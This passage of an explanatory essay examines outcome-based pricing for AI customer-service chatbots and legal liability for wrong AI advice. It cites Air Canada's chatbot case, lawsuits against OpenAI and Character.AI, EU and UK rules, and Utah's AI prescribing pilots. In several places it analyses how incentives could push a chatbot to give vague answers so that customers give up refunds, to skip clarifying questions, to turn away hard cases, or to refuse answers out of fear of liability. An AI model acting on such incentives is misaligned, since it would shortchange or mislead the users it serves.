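All these payments reward a good answer, but a judge can like an answer that later turns out badly for the user. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) calculates how large a payment must be to make a provider switch to a better, more expensive model when the provider also chooses how many tokens to use. It assumes that checking is free and leaves for later work questions without a known right answer, which include most requests for personal advice.

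### Chatbots that charge for each resolved query

Paying by results is already common enough in customer service to have standard prices. Intercom charges companies 99 cents per outcome for Fin, a chatbot that answers their customers' questions. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) reports the prices of Zendesk, a competitor. Salesforce introduced a similar product in June, according to *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment* (Dotson, 2026), and *Salesforce cobra 2 dólares por ticket resuelto* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes its terms. Sierra makes chatbots for large companies, and its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains how it agrees on results with each client.

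| Product | Price per result | What counts as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or asks for nothing more for 24 hours |
| Zendesk's AI agents | $1.50 if bought in advance, otherwise $2 | The customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours, and a language model judges the request resolved |
| Zendesk Unlimited | From $0.99 | AI, a human or both resolve the customer's issue |
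| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | The AI resolves the question, and the customer neither leaves nor asks for a human |
| Sierra | Agreed with each client | A resolved conversation, a saved cancellation or an extra sale, for example |

In August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun offering such terms to some major customers. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

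This kind of pricing moves the cost of failed attempts from the buyer to the seller. When Intercom priced Fin at 99 cents per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan. Suppose each conversation costs the seller 60 cents. Raising the share that the chatbot resolves from half to two-thirds would cut the cost per resolution from $1.20 to 90 cents. Intercom's chief executive says Fin's profit margins later reached those of ordinary software. That fits the theory that the pricing encouraged improvement, though cheaper models probably helped too.

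Under the bonus condition, a seller paid 99 cents per resolution will spend up to 9.9 cents to raise the chance of a resolution by ten percentage points, because that increase earns it another 9.9 cents on average. At the token prices for the pension conversation, GPT-6 Astra costs 28 cents more than GPT-6 Sol. The seller would therefore choose Astra for such a conversation only if it raised the chance of a resolution by more than 28 percentage points.

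### Silence counted as success

Most disputes about these prices concern customers who stop replying, who may have the answer they needed or may have given up. Under its billing rules for Fin, Intercom counts both cases as an "assumed resolution" and charges the company using Fin 99 cents, even when a frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human.

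The payments company Stripe, in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, writes that Intercom charges for Fin only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Intercom's rules contradict this by also allowing charges without that confirmation, and those charges could be a large part of the bill.

Under the rules, Intercom earns 99 cents if a customer goes silent after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if she goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question. A seller therefore has a reason to make its chatbot answer sooner and ask fewer questions. That may not matter when a customer has lost a parcel, but it would be much worse if a pension adviser didn't ask about debts.

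Zendesk's earlier rules were looser in one respect. According to Zendesk, they counted some automatic replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor the client company's staff replied within 72 hours. If staff took four days to reply, Zendesk could therefore bill for an unanswered request as a resolution. In a 2024 comment on a Zendesk forum discussion titled *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a client with 14 support staff complained that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. Her plan allowed for 210 a month, and she expected to pay over $10,000 a year more. She wanted Zendesk to count a resolution only when someone clicked to confirm it.

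In May 2026 Zendesk (2026) acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what it billed for and stopped charging for those automatic replies. It now distinguishes "verified" resolutions, which pass the language model's check, from "contained" ones, which don't pass and are free. But both count towards the success rate that companies see. Suppose that of 100 conversations, 50 pass the check, 20 fail it without any follow-up, and 30 don't count as automated resolutions. The success rate would have been 50% before the change and would be 70% now, even though the chatbot performs no better.

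In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, Zendesk criticises platforms that log a resolution after a short wait "whether the customer got what they needed or not." Zendesk's own check is stricter than waiting, but it uses only the text of the conversation, so it can't show whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also runs the check and earns $1.50 or $2 when a conversation passes. Saig and colleagues designed a contract in which the buyer controls the checking, which is safer. A company could do the same by asking a random sample of its customers a week later whether their problem was solved.

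Zendesk Unlimited, which launched in November, avoids some of these arguments by also charging when a human resolves the issue. In *Zendesk launches outcome AI platform with new pricing*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Zendesk assesses outcomes for quality before it counts them, and that the plan has no charge per staff member. However, Zendesk can still collect its fee if the AI fails and the client's own employee finishes the job, so it has less reason to improve the AI than if it were paid only when the AI succeeded.

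### Whose result counts

In all these contracts the company pays, not the customer who asks the question. The chatbot's maker therefore has a financial interest in the result the company wants, which may be the opposite of what the customer wants.

Suppose an airline passenger is entitled to a $200 refund and asks a chatbot for it. The table uses Fin's price and rules.

| What happens | Passenger receives | Airline pays | Chatbot's maker earns |
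|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot arranges the refund | $200 | $200.99 | $0.99 |
| The chatbot gives a vague answer and she gives up | $0 | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| She asks for a human, who arranges the refund | $200 | $200 and staff time | $0 |

The maker earns the same from the first two rows, so it has no financial stake in whether the passenger gets her money. The airline saves $200 if she gives up, so it has little reason to dispute the 99 cents. It may lose her as a customer, but that matters less if she was never going to use the airline again than if she flies with it every month.

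Fees for some results put the chatbot provider's interests directly in conflict with the user's. If Sierra earns a fee for each cancellation it prevents, it earns nothing when it helps a subscriber leave, even if leaving is best for her. An upsell fee is a sales commission (s × q in the formula). Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Amazon guidance that suggests paying an AI recruiter for each candidate it screens and each person the company hires. Neither payment depends on whether the job suits the person hired.

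These contracts may work well for the companies that sign them, and a customer who only wants to reset a password wants the same thing as the company. But the contracts are not evidence that AI advisers would serve users better if they were paid according to the user's result, because the contracts don't tie pay to that result.

### Luck and late results

Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) argues that charging by results works only when the software does the work itself and the result can clearly be traced to it. Otherwise, the two sides get into an "endless debate". Personal advice meets neither condition, because the user makes the decision, and the stock market, her employer or her health may affect the result more than the advice does.

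Measuring results against a benchmark removes some of the effect of luck, as the index does in a fulcrum fee. An adviser could earn a bonus for recommending a fund that beats the average fund of its kind after fees. In the best case, careful advice always succeeds and careless advice never does, so a $2 bonus gives the adviser a reason to spend up to $2 on care. But few decisions have such a benchmark. No index shows how someone who left her job would have done if she had stayed. In the United States, the ban on performance fees could also restrict bonuses for investment advice.

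Judging a provider on many users at once also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose 1,000 people ask similar questions, and the provider has to use the same model for all of them. If care raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, about 600 will succeed with care and 500 without it, and chance alone will rarely move either number by 50. A single payment of about $2,003, made only if at least 550 succeed, would cover the $2,000 cost of care. Paying a $20 bonus for each success would cost about $12,000 for the same care.

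The saving depends on users' luck being independent. A stock market crash would hit all 1,000 savers together, so the provider would still need a benchmark. A provider that could take care with only some users would also do just enough to be confident of reaching 550.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends this approach to services with no fixed end, such as subscriptions. Payment depends on a running tally of how much better the results fit a careful provider than a careless one. In the example, each success would multiply the tally by 1.2 (60% divided by 50%) and each failure by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). On average, a careless provider's tally would stay at 1, while a careful provider's would grow by 4% with each user.

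Late results need a different solution, because a provider cares less about money it may receive in ten years. If each year's delay divides a payment's value to the provider by 1.1, a $20 bonus has to grow to about $52 to have the same effect after ten years. The user could put the money in *escrow*, where a neutral third party holds it until the result is known. If the account earns 6% a year, a deposit of about $29 today would be enough.

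Escrow can also hold the provider's money, so the provider can be fined if its advice fails. Suppose the user and the provider each deposit $10. If the advice succeeds, the provider gets the full $20; otherwise, the user gets it. This arrangement is the last row of the first table, so the $10 surplus disappears. The money is also safe if the provider goes out of business.

But deposits become expensive at the scale of a popular chatbot. If OpenAI put aside $10 for each of the 200 million people a month who use ChatGPT for financial planning, one month's deposits would tie up $2 billion, perhaps for decades. The third party would also have to decide what counts as success, since the user gains $20 by reporting a failure.

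### Users who ignore the advice, and hard cases

Users may also ignore the advice they ask for. If only half follow it, care raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 55% instead of 60%, and the bonus has to double to $40.

The provider could instead earn a bonus based on how its recommendation performed, whether or not the user followed it. An independent record would show which fund the chatbot recommended and when, and anyone could later calculate how $10,000 in that fund would have done. This is fairer to the provider, but it removes the reward for making the advice clear and convincing. That matters because even perfect advice may do users very little good if they don't act on it, and the German brokerage's customers hardly followed good advice.

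Paying advisers for success also encourages them to choose clients who would probably succeed anyway. Suppose $2 of care raises one client's chance of clearing her debts from 80% to 90%, and another's from 10% to 20%. The care helps both equally, but with a $20 bonus for each success, the adviser expects to keep $16 from the first client and $2 from the second after paying for the care. An adviser with limited time would take the first, and a chatbot could turn away the second without appearing to, by telling her to see a professional.

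One remedy is to charge the adviser in advance $20 × p0, where p0 is the client's chance of success without the adviser's care. The charge is $16 for the first client and $2 for the second. The adviser then expects only to cover the cost of its care with either client, so it has no reason to prefer one. However, someone independent has to estimate p0 for each person. If the estimate leaves out something the adviser can see, such as a client's unsteady job, the adviser can still pick clients whose chances are better than estimated.

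### What a bonus leaves out

An adviser does several things for a client, and a contract can usually measure only some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer rewards only one, a larger reward draws effort away from the other. In a standard example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

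Suppose the woman with $10,000 also owes $3,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Moving to a cheaper fund would save her $50 a year, while paying off the card would save her $600. If her adviser's bonus depends on how much it lowers her fund fees, the adviser has a reason to use all its computing to compare funds and none to ask about debts. She would then pay a bonus for saving $50 without learning that she could save $600 by paying off the card.

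A broader bonus, based on everything she owns minus everything she owes, would help in this case because it would cover both the fund and the card. But it would also depend on her salary, her spending and the price of her house, so it would bring back the luck that the benchmark removed. It still wouldn't measure how much she worries about money.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus for the tasks that are easier to measure. They assume that people do some good work without a bonus, as many teachers do. Their conclusion is one of the better arguments for paying an AI adviser the same whatever the user's outcome. A model trained to be generally helpful may already ask users about their debts, and a bonus for recommending cheap funds would give the company a reason to remove the question.

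### Paying for accurate forecasts

A provider could also earn money for forecasting well instead of for the user's success. Suppose a woman has an offer from a small company and asks a chatbot how likely the company is to survive for two years. The *Brier score*, which meteorologists have long used to judge weather forecasts, measures how far the forecast was from what happened:

Score = (q − o)²

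Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the company survives and 0 if it fails. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. The table shows why an adviser who believes the chance is 70% does best by being honest.

| Adviser says | Score if the company survives | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

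If the true chance is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p × (1 − p). The adviser can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Exaggerating in either direction therefore costs the adviser money. Unlike a bonus paid only for success, the score doesn't reward a gamble.

Basing pay on the score can reward research as well as honesty. Suppose $2 of research would show that the company's chance is either 90% or 50%, with each equally likely. The expected score would then be 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17, compared with 0.21 without the research. To make this 0.04 improvement worth $2, the adviser's pay has to fall by $50 for each full point of the score. If the adviser can never owe money, its pay has to start at $50, so its expected pay is $41.50 for $2 of research. If it can lose money, its pay can start at $10.50, which reduces its expected pay to $2.

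A forecast can also be scored whether or not the user follows the advice, as long as someone can later check it. But if only the option she chooses produces a result to check, the adviser has a reason to steer her towards whichever option is easier to predict. Her present employer has a 95% chance of surviving. If the new company's chance is 50%, an honest forecaster's expected score is about 0.05 if she stays and 0.25 if she moves. An adviser that loses $50 for each point therefore earns about $10 more, on average, if she stays.

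Paying for the difference between the score of the adviser's forecast and the score of a simple statistical estimate, such as the survival rate of similar companies, would remove this incentive. The p × (1 − p) part is the same for both forecasts and cancels out, so the adviser earns more only by being more accurate than the estimate. Someone other than the provider would still have to choose the questions, or the provider could make easy money by forecasting things that any careful adviser would know but the simple estimate would miss. The woman also needs to know more than the company's chance of survival, and payment for accurate forecasts gives the provider no reason to ask whether she would enjoy the job.

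## Liability for wrong AI advice

A provider can owe users money for bad advice even if no contract mentions results, because a court can order it to compensate them. In the formula for a provider's income this is L, which is close to zero for most AI advice today. It depends on three things:

L = chance of a loss × chance of a successful claim × compensation

Suppose bad advice costs 2 in every 100 users $2,000 each, and one in ten of those users recovers the money from the provider. L is 0.02 × 0.1 × $2,000, or $4 for each user who asks. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, OpenAI charges 35 cents for the pension conversation, so even occasional claims would matter more to it than what it earns from the answer. Liability also has an advantage over a bonus for success, because it pays the provider nothing when risky advice happens to succeed.

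### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, a provider pays for a loss only if it took less care than the law expects. Under *strict liability*, it pays however careful it was. (In practice the user usually has to show that the product was defective, which the example below ignores.)

Suppose a provider can answer a question without checking, run an ordinary check for $1, or run an exhaustive check for $15. Suppose also that a court would regard the ordinary check as careful enough, and that every user entitled to compensation claims it.

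| Provider's choice | Chance of a $2,000 loss | Average loss | Provider's cost under negligence | Provider's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Ordinary check ($1) | 1% | $20 | $1 | $21 |
| Exhaustive check ($15) | 0.5% | $10 | $15 | $25 |

Without liability, the provider would skip the ordinary check and save $1. Negligence and strict liability both make that check the provider's cheapest choice. It is also the best choice overall, since the exhaustive check costs another $14 and prevents only $10 of losses. The user bears the remaining $20 of losses under negligence, while the provider bears them under strict liability.

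Strict liability suits advice that users and courts can't inspect, because nobody has to decide whether the provider was careful. It also rewards precautions that a court would not think to require. If an engineer finds a fix that costs 50 cents per question and halves the remaining losses, a strictly liable provider saves $9.50 per question by using it, while a provider liable only for negligence saves nothing. But the strictly liable provider has to recover $21 per question, which is more than the $20 that ChatGPT Plus costs for a month.

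Both rules fail if too few people claim. Under negligence, the $1 check pays for itself only if at least 2.5% of users who lose money recover it. Under strict liability the figure is 5%, because a careful provider still has to pay for some losses. Claims can be rarer than that. Localio and colleagues estimated in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991) that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. Their physical injuries were easier to notice than an expensive pension fund.

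### A market with and without liability

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested liability in a laboratory market with 936 students. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a minor or a major repair, and didn't know which. The seller set a price for each repair, found out which one the buyer needed, and then chose what to provide and what to charge for. A minor repair cost the seller 2 and a major one cost 6. The buyer gained 10 if the repair was sufficient and nothing otherwise. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

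A seller who charged 8 for a major repair earned 2 by doing it, but 6 by doing only the minor repair. A buyer who needed the major repair but got the minor one lost 8.

The researchers tried two safeguards. With *liability*, sellers had to provide a sufficient repair. With *verifiability*, buyers could see which repair they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for a major repair after doing a minor one. They could still do a minor repair when the buyer needed a major one.

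| | Neither | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Buyers needing a major repair who got a minor one | 53% | 60% | None | None |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyer's average profit | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Without liability, buyers would have earned more by staying out of the market and collecting the 1.6 for not trading. Verifiability made no significant difference to trade or to the gains achieved. In theory it should have worked as well as liability, because sellers could win trust by pricing the minor repair at 6 and the major repair at 10, which earns them 4 either way. Only about 4% of offers made the two repairs equally profitable. Most made the minor repair more profitable, and sellers favored it.

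A user who could confirm which model wrote her answer would be in much the same position as these buyers. She would know that she had received the GPT-6 Sol she paid for, but not that her question needed Astra.

Reputation and competition didn't replace liability either. Without liability or verifiability, letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before produced 27% of the possible gains, and letting them choose among sellers produced 13%. Neither figure differed significantly from the 18% produced without reputation or competition. This weakens the argument that users can discipline a careless chatbot by switching. Under liability alone, sellers who did a minor repair charged for a major one 75% of the time. Adding competition to liability helped buyers by pushing prices down.

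Liability worked this well partly because it was perfectly enforced. The software removed the option of doing too little, whereas a real seller can do too little and hope that nobody sues. A seller in the experiment saved 4 by providing an insufficient repair. If a court made the seller pay the buyer 10 for it, the chance of having to pay would need to be at least 40% to remove the temptation. However, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in every round with neither safeguard, so some sellers take care even without an incentive.

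### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on chatbot advice involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page showing that Air Canada's policy didn't allow this. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within days, but Air Canada refused.

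In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another.

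Rivers applied the law of *negligent misrepresentation*, under which the customer has to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. What it told the customer was untrue or misleading.
3. It was careless in saying so.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

Moffatt could prove all five points unusually easily. A screenshot recorded the advice, the airline's policy showed it was wrong, and the loss was the difference between two fares. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, plus interest and fees that brought the total to C$812.02. A saver who received bad pension advice would struggle to prove the third and fifth points.

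The decision has limited force. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. It also concerned a company's statements about its own prices, and did not address whether the maker of a general chatbot owes a duty to everyone who asks it a question.

The award would not have deterred an airline that cared only about profit. Moffatt would not have bought a last-minute, full-fare ticket without the wrong answer, so the error brought Air Canada a sale. If ten customers each overpaid by C$650.88 and only one claimed, the airline would collect about C$6,500 extra and pay out C$812. Air Canada did say it would update the chatbot after Moffatt complained, but probably more out of embarrassment than because of the money.

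### Lawsuits against the makers of chatbots

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against the maker of a general chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court found that OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, that the journalist hadn't believed the answer, and that Walters had suffered no loss. A user who believed a chatbot and lost money would have a better case on the last two points, but the company could still rely on its warnings.

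In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. She had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. This matters because American law often imposes strict liability for defective products, but not for services. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the design was defective.

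The parents of a 16-year-old made similar claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility, and its defence relies partly on its terms of use.

Claims over legal advice can also come from someone other than the user. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer wants OpenAI to pay its legal fees for answering her filings. If such claims succeed, L will include harm to people who never used the chatbot.

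None of these cases decides whether a saver can recover money lost by following a chatbot's advice. American courts are generally more willing to award compensation for injuries caused by carelessness than for purely financial losses, so the cases about deaths may not show how a court would treat a saver's claim.

### Terms of service

A company can try to reduce its liability by telling users not to rely on its answers. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank vouched for a customer's finances "without responsibility", and an advertising agency that relied on this reference lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted for the first time that someone could be liable for purely financial loss caused by careless advice, but held that the bank's disclaimer protected it.

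In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor who had missed an unsupported chimney relied on a similar disclaimer and lost. Parliament had by then required disclaimers to be reasonable. The judges thought the buyer of a modest house could hardly be expected to pay for a second survey, while the surveyor could insure against mistakes. This reasoning might help someone who asked a chatbot because she couldn't afford an adviser. But the house buyer had paid for the survey, and a court may expect less of free advice.

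In its terms of use, OpenAI has told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. For American users, the 2025 terms also capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A Plus subscriber could therefore recover at most $240 of a $2,000 loss.

The cap can change the provider's behaviour as well as the user's compensation. In the example with the $1 check, the cap cuts a careless provider's average bill from $40 to $4.80 per question. The check is still worthwhile if every user claims, but if only one in ten does, the average bill is 48 cents and the provider saves money by skipping the check.

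*Moffatt* doesn't show whether such terms would be enforceable. Air Canada said its contract protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of evidence.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes producers strictly liable for harm from defective products and explicitly counts software as a product. It is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A producer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

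Most money advice nonetheless falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability on its own. A patient who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice might have a claim under the directive, but the woman who ends up with $7,600 less in her pension would not, however badly the chatbot had been designed.

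Even the patient's claim could fail, because the preamble also states that information is not a product. This exception protects, for example, the publisher of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or only information that the software delivered. Treating it as information would exclude most advice from the directive. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and the company can change how it writes them. A wrong answer is therefore more like a fault in a medical device than a misprint in a book.

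People who lose money because of wrong AI advice can still claim under their country's ordinary contract and negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Britain leaves general chatbots unlicensed

In Britain, whether people can be compensated for bad financial advice depends on who gave it. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) notes that a licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care, carries insurance against claims and answers to a regulator, while the makers of general AI models have none of these obligations. ShareSoc's *The Mills Review*, a commentary from an investors' group, gives the example of someone near retirement with £100,000 to invest. If she asks a regulated adviser, she may be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman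 Service, and a compensation scheme may pay if the firm fails. She has neither protection if she asks a chatbot instead.

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its senior officials, to examine how AI would change financial services for ordinary customers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of British adults trust general chatbots for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal way to seek compensation. The charity Citizens Advice reports in its response, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, that clients have been harmed by acting on bad advice from chatbots. Its advisers also meet clients who won't believe them when a chatbot has said something different.

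British financial regulation applies to activities, whoever carries them out, so a bank, a technology company or, in Mills's example, a dentist needs permission to give regulated advice. Deciding when a conversation becomes regulated advice is difficult. Within a few minutes, a chatbot might explain what an index fund is, compare two of them, then ask about the user's age and savings and suggest one.

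Mills also notes that chatbot makers are beginning to earn money from referrals and paid placement. A chatbot could come to resemble a commission broker before any regulator decides whether to treat it as one.

Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) emphasises that Mills did not recommend licensing general chatbots now. The review instead urged the FCA to study them within three to six months, which would mean finishing by early January 2027. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or leave things as they are. As an intermediate option, Mills suggested that the Treasury could bring particular activities under FCA rules without requiring the company to obtain a full licence.

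The FCA responded in October with a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The regulator is including six of Mills's seven recommendations in its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Rusu asked the makers of general chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. The FCA says these chatbots are outside its remit, but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. A few days later, its head of consumer investments said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

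Users need better information. EconoTimes cites an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, in which 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought financial information from AI was regulated. In a larger survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew there was no formal way to seek compensation after advice from a general AI tool.

But a disclaimer doesn't give anyone a way to complain, and the experiments with "Sponsored" labels suggest that many people would follow the advice anyway. A disclaimer could even make users worse off, because after *Hedley Byrne* and *Walters*, a company that has clearly warned them not to rely on its advice has a stronger defence when they do. The FCA's request would then lower L without improving the advice.

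Access to the Ombudsman would raise L by increasing the chance of a successful claim, which is its weakest part. Complaining is free for the customer and doesn't require a lawyer. Someone who has lost £600 will rarely sue an American technology company, but might well fill in a complaint form. The FCA's choice would be easier to defend if it had set a date for deciding whether disclaimers were working.

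### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah has conditionally allowed AI to do part of a licensed professional's job. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with the health company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

Politico reported that month that the AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not for painkillers prone to abuse or drugs for attention deficit disorder. Patients pay $4 per renewal. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI can act without individual review. Doctronic has also taken out malpractice insurance that covers the AI and is meant to hold it to the same standard as a doctor.

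A second pilot began on October 5 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
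- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so its mistakes are unlikely to be fatal.

Doctronic's $4 fee doesn't depend on the patient's health. If the company earns it only when the AI renews a prescription, then, like a broker paid on commission, it has a financial reason to approve renewals. Liability gives it a reason to avoid harmful ones. If a harmful renewal led to an average claim of $100,000, one such claim in every 25,000 renewals would use up all the fees from those renewals. An insurer would therefore want to know a lot about the AI's error rate before covering it.

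The early reviews can find common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions. A physician who reviews 250 of them has a 78% chance of seeing no such error, and even after 500 the chance is 61%. Nolla's weekly sample will catch some of the errors that the early reviews miss. Liability matters most for the errors that both miss, because it still applies after the physician's reviews have ended.

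Utah chose tasks for which both review and liability work fairly well. Doctronic renews prescriptions for drugs that a doctor has already decided the patient needs, another doctor can check the AI's decision against an accepted standard, and a bad reaction often appears within weeks. Advice on whether to leave a job has none of these features. Utah's approach could extend to comparing two similar pension funds, but probably not to most of what people ask a general chatbot.

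### Refusals and the loss of free advice

A common objection to liability is that providers would protect themselves by refusing to answer. A provider that earns 10 cents from an answer loses money on average if its chance of having to pay out $2,000 is more than 1 in 20,000. It would then refuse, even if the answer were worth $100 to the user. Doctors sometimes protect themselves from liability by ordering tests that patients don't need.

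Refusals are limited because users notice them. A saver who can't tell good pension advice from bad can still tell when a chatbot has declined to help, and may try another. Reputation therefore discourages refusals more effectively than it discourages bad advice. It is less effective against vague answers with several warnings attached. A regulator could reduce providers' fear of liability by publishing a list of checks, such as asking about debts and comparing fees, and treating a provider that had made them as careful.

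The threat to free advice is more serious under strict liability. Suppose the unchecked answers in the earlier example bring users an average benefit of $60 and an average loss of $40. Users gain $20, so they would be right to keep asking. But a strictly liable provider would pay the $40 and receive almost none of the $60, so it would have to charge for the answers or stop giving them. Wealthier users could afford a charge, but many of the 91% of British adults who receive no regulated advice could not.

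Providers make this argument against proposals for liability. It seems right about strict liability for all advice, but it is much weaker against negligence liability, which would cost a careful provider only the $1 check. Even $1 is a lot for a free service, but a provider could check only the few questions that put $2,000 at risk. The losses occur even without liability, and at present users bear them, including those that a $1 check would have prevented.

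### Proving that the advice caused the loss

Someone who loses money after following careless advice might have lost it anyway. In the table, 2% of users lose money without the check and 1% lose it with the check, so carelessness caused only half of the losses. Courts normally require a claimant to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, and no user in this example could do so, because the probability is exactly 50%. If skipping the check raised the risk from 1% to 3%, every user who lost money could meet the standard, and the provider would pay for all the losses, including the third that would have happened anyway.

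Proportional compensation would avoid this jump. The careless provider would pay each user half of her loss in the first case and two-thirds in the second, so its total payments would match the harm it caused. Courts have used this approach occasionally, mostly for diseases with several possible causes. To apply it to advice, they would need reliable estimates of how often users lose money with and without the check.

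AI companies are unusually able to provide estimates of how much their carelessness raised the chance of bad advice. A human adviser may keep only a page of notes from a conversation with a client, while a chatbot's provider can keep every word, along with the model and settings it used. An expert can put the same question to the same model 1,000 times, with and without the check the provider omitted, and count the bad answers. This wouldn't show whether a particular user followed the advice or would have bought the recommended fund anyway. Users would also need a right to see the records, since the provider holds most of them.

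### Providers too small to pay, and insurance

Liability can't deter a company from causing losses larger than it could pay. Suppose a start-up with $100,000 offers a pension chatbot that gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer, and each loses $2,000. The start-up owes $2 million but can pay only 5% of it. Losses too large for the company to pay are more likely with AI because it repeats its mistakes, whereas a human adviser's mistakes tend to be scattered across clients.

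The usual remedy for professionals is compulsory insurance. It ensures that victims receive their money, but it can bring back moral hazard, because the insured provider no longer pays for its carelessness. Whether it does depends on how the insurer sets the premium. For example, users' claims against a strictly liable provider in the table average $20 per question with the ordinary check and $40 without it.

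| Insurer's price per question | With the check | Without the check | Provider saves money by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every provider | $30 + $1 | $30 | Skipping the check |
| Based on expected claims | $20 + $1 | $40 | Making the check |

Insurers often estimate future claims from past ones, as they do for drivers. This would work for advice about prescriptions, where problems appear quickly, but it would work badly for advice about pensions, where claims might arrive 20 years after the premium. An insurer could instead ask the chatbot several hundred pension questions before setting a price, and have experts mark the answers. This would let the insurer identify bad answers that a user couldn't recognize. It would also have a financial reason to find them that an outside researcher lacks, because it would have to pay the resulting claims.

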